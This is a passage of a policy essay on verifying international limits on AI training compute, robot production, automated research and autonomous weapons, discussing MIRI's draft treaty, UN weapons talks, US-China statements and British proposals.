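| Training compute | Chips, data centres and electricity use | Hide chips or use them more efficiently | Well for the largest runs |
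| Robot numbers | Robots leaving a few dozen factories | Stockpile parts or build specialised machines | Fairly well |
| Factory staffing | Workers and equipment on site | Employ people whose work is unnecessary | Fairly well, if inspectors can get in |
| Human approval | Records of each approval | Approve without reading, or fake the records | Badly |
| AI-run research | Computer logs and interviews with researchers | Credit an AI's ideas to a person | Badly |

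A 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good precedent for counting robots. The two countries agreed to destroy a whole class of land-based missiles, and for 13 years inspectors from each country watched the gates of a missile factory in the other. Inspectors could count humanoid robots in much the same way, though they would find it harder to tell whether a car factory had started making robot arms.

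Inspectors could also count the staff in a chip factory, but they would have to go inside, and neither government would want its rival's engineers looking around its most advanced plants. The inspectors would also have to stay long enough to see whether the factory could run without its staff.

Rules that require human approval are especially hard to check in weapons. A drone that waits for a person's permission can look identical to one that does not, and its owner could remove the requirement with a software update as soon as a war starts.

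To detect forbidden AI research, MIRI's draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and spies, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest somebody had done forbidden research. These checks would get weaker as AI took over the research, because a secret project with ten human staff has far fewer potential whistleblowers than one with a thousand.

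Inspectors also have to be quick. If a country secretly doubles its robots every *D* years and inspectors take *d* years to notice, it will by then have 2^(*d*/*D*) times as many robots as it declared. If robots double every year, a six-month delay would give the country 41% more than it declared, and a two-year delay would give it four times as many.

### Why compute caps are so popular

Proposals for an international halt, such as Aguirre's, often centre on a compute cap because chips are the easiest part of AI to count. Few factories make them, and training a leading model takes many thousands. With a numerical cap, governments also would not have to agree on what counts as an agent or when research is automated. Inspectors enforcing the cap could watch for other uses of chips too, since running millions of agents also requires many chips.

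MIRI's draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. The coalition would also search for existing chips, because each side would suspect the other of hiding some.

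An H100 can do about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so a run at the upper limit would take:

10²⁴ / (5 × 10¹⁴) = 2 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 63 chip-years

Sixteen hidden chips would take four years to reach the ban threshold but could reach the lower threshold in two weeks. The rule would therefore be much better at preventing secret large runs than secret medium ones.

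In 23 days, a thousand chips could reach MIRI's proposed cap on computing for a training run, while using roughly as much electricity as a thousand American homes. Satellites and electricity records can reveal today's largest training runs but would probably miss one that small, so enforcing the cap would depend on finding the chips themselves. MIRI chose a low cap because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing as the cap would allow.

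A compute cap also misses several ways to make AI more capable. Better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After five years, a model that once took 1,000 chips would take about four:

1,000 / 3⁵ ≈ 4

Some advances come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. MIRI would therefore restrict research too, though it admits this is normally a bad idea. Without such limits, governments might eventually have to monitor home computers.

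The cap would also leave existing models running. MIRI warns that governments must act before anyone trains an AI that can do much of AI research, or they will need more intrusive controls on how people use it. But by August 2026 Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so an agreement signed now would have to limit what existing models do as well as the training of new ones.

For the same reason, a compute cap would not keep people essential in factories. Today's models can control robots, and MIRI would make exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars. A company could obey the cap and keep replacing the technicians in its chip factories. The cap would probably slow this by delaying better models, but only limits on robots or rules on staffing would address it directly.

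Another weakness of MIRI's draft is that it would leave existing chips where they are. A country that left the agreement could quickly start a huge training run. It might need ten years or more if governments had dismantled the chips and their factories, as Krueger proposes. The coalition could respond to a withdrawal with sanctions and eventually sabotage. MIRI accepts that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist and suggests starting with measures that build trust and transparency.

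### Promises about weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. These weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2026 the convention's 128 parties met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a treaty, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. But the convention works by consensus, and opposition from the United States and Russia prevented the parties from agreeing to negotiate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

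The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing laws of war already covered such weapons. The conference failed to agree on negotiations and instead gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft a text, leaving open whether it would be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of agreement on negotiations and repeated its call for binding rules.

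The convention has not produced a new law on weapons in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Its members banned lasers designed to blind people in 1995, but no major army relied on those lasers, which are far less useful in war than autonomous drones.

Countries that support limits on AI could negotiate a treaty without those that object, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave it because they feared Russia. Even countries that sincerely support a limit may abandon it when a dangerous neighbour does not follow it.

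Limits on AI have been easier to agree on for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Neither leader had much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war, so they gave up little by making the promise. It was a short political statement with no inspections, and outsiders cannot tell whether it changed anything in either country's command system.

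Donald Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, agreeing that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Faisal (2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Because Bessent's wording covers only "major" actions, a commander could let a thousand drones choose their own targets and call each attack minor.

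Such promises can fail badly if nobody can check them. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. A public promise may still be a useful first step, because it gives officials a reason to discuss what keeping it would involve.

### What China and Britain want

China's leaders publicly support human control of AI. At the White House in September 2026, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs on AI (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). The two governments then announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation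 On AI* (2026)). In November, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

It is hard to know how much China would give up. Xi risks little by calling for cooperation while Trump refuses it, and a slowdown in AI development would help China catch up with American companies. None of these calls would limit robots or automated factories, where China is strongest. Either country could test the other's sincerity by proposing something small, such as letting inspectors from each country visit one of the other's large data centres.

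In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a much stricter proposal in September, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the government opposes. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. The bill would ban the development of any AI able to seriously damage British security by overpowering or getting around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. It would also require ministers to monitor computing power and work towards an international ban.

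The same bill would make it a crime to pursue AI research conducted by systems with "material autonomy". A system would have this autonomy if it shaped the aims or methods of the research without a person's approval before each important stage. ControlAI defines research to include designing, making and testing AI chips and other computing infrastructure. The bill could therefore keep people involved in parts of AI production as well as in the design of new models. But it includes no test of whether the person approving each stage understands the plan.

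More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Bills introduced by ordinary MPs very rarely become law without government support.

Burnham has instead called for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which he hopes to reach while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should tell governments and the public about risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could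 outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the announcement followed a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that no reliable proof exists that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems.

The compact's first aim is close to a definition of human control, but it sets no limit on training, robots or automated research. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards, which could add some of the missing detail. The G20 works by consensus, so members such as the United States, China and Russia could each weaken the compact, much as the United States and Russia blocked negotiations on a weapons treaty in Geneva. An agreement on reporting incidents seems much more likely than one on limiting automation.

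### Would authoritarian states have an advantage?

Democracies may refuse to limit robots if they expect dictatorships to build them faster. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. Such a state could become industrially dominant even if a rival built AGI first. They also discuss how a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's might gain the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance.

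An authoritarian government might have an advantage because it can make its people consume less and invest more. China invests about 40% of its output, while the United States invests about 20%. In Binder's calculation, an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. If growth is proportional to investment, it would double every 25 months at China's rate and every 50 months at America's. If both economies started at the same size, China's would be twice as large as America's after about four years.

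That calculation probably overstates the gap. American investors would put far more money into robots that paid for themselves in a year, and the government could borrow to build factories, as it did in the Second World War. China's strength also comes from its existing factories and suppliers, which dictatorship alone did not produce. Russia and North Korea are authoritarian too, and neither is likely to lead an industrial explosion. China still trails in making advanced chips, which robots and their AI systems need.

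Authoritarian governments might enforce limits on their own companies more easily, but outsiders would have more trouble confirming that they had. A Chinese engineer who exposed a secret robot factory would take a much greater risk than an American one. Rulers might also welcome robot soldiers that never refuse an order, though they have as much to lose from an AI takeover as anyone.

The United States and China have different strengths, which could make a deal easier. The United States would lose its lead if an agreement limited only AI training, and China would lose most of its lead in humanoids if it limited only robots. If an agreement covered both, each country would give up something its rival feared.

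### What could one country achieve alone?

If only one country stopped developing AI, it would gain little time. MIRI estimates in a draft that an American pause might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. A British ban would gain even less time because it would mainly affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but could train its models elsewhere.

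Acting alone could also make things worse if the country that stopped was the more careful one. A six-month pause would be useful if researchers had an urgent safety problem to solve, but the country would need a plan for when its rival caught up.

Some limits would protect a country even if its rivals ignored them. If British banks required a person to confirm large payments, an AI agent running abroad could not easily empty British accounts. Shutdown receivers would make the robots within a country's borders safer. If that country were a large market, the receivers could also spread abroad, because manufacturers might find it cheaper to put the same one in every robot they sold. Keeping soldiers and police human could protect citizens from their own government, although it might weaken the army.

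A limit on robot production would do little if only one country adopted it. If a country with a tenth of the world's robot factories stopped production and output elsewhere doubled every year, world production would be delayed by less than two months. But a small country can have a large effect if everyone depends on something it makes. The Netherlands could require ASML to keep human specialists servicing its lithography machines, and that rule would reach chip factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States without a treaty. A strict rule would also give other countries a reason to build their own machines, as China is already trying to do.
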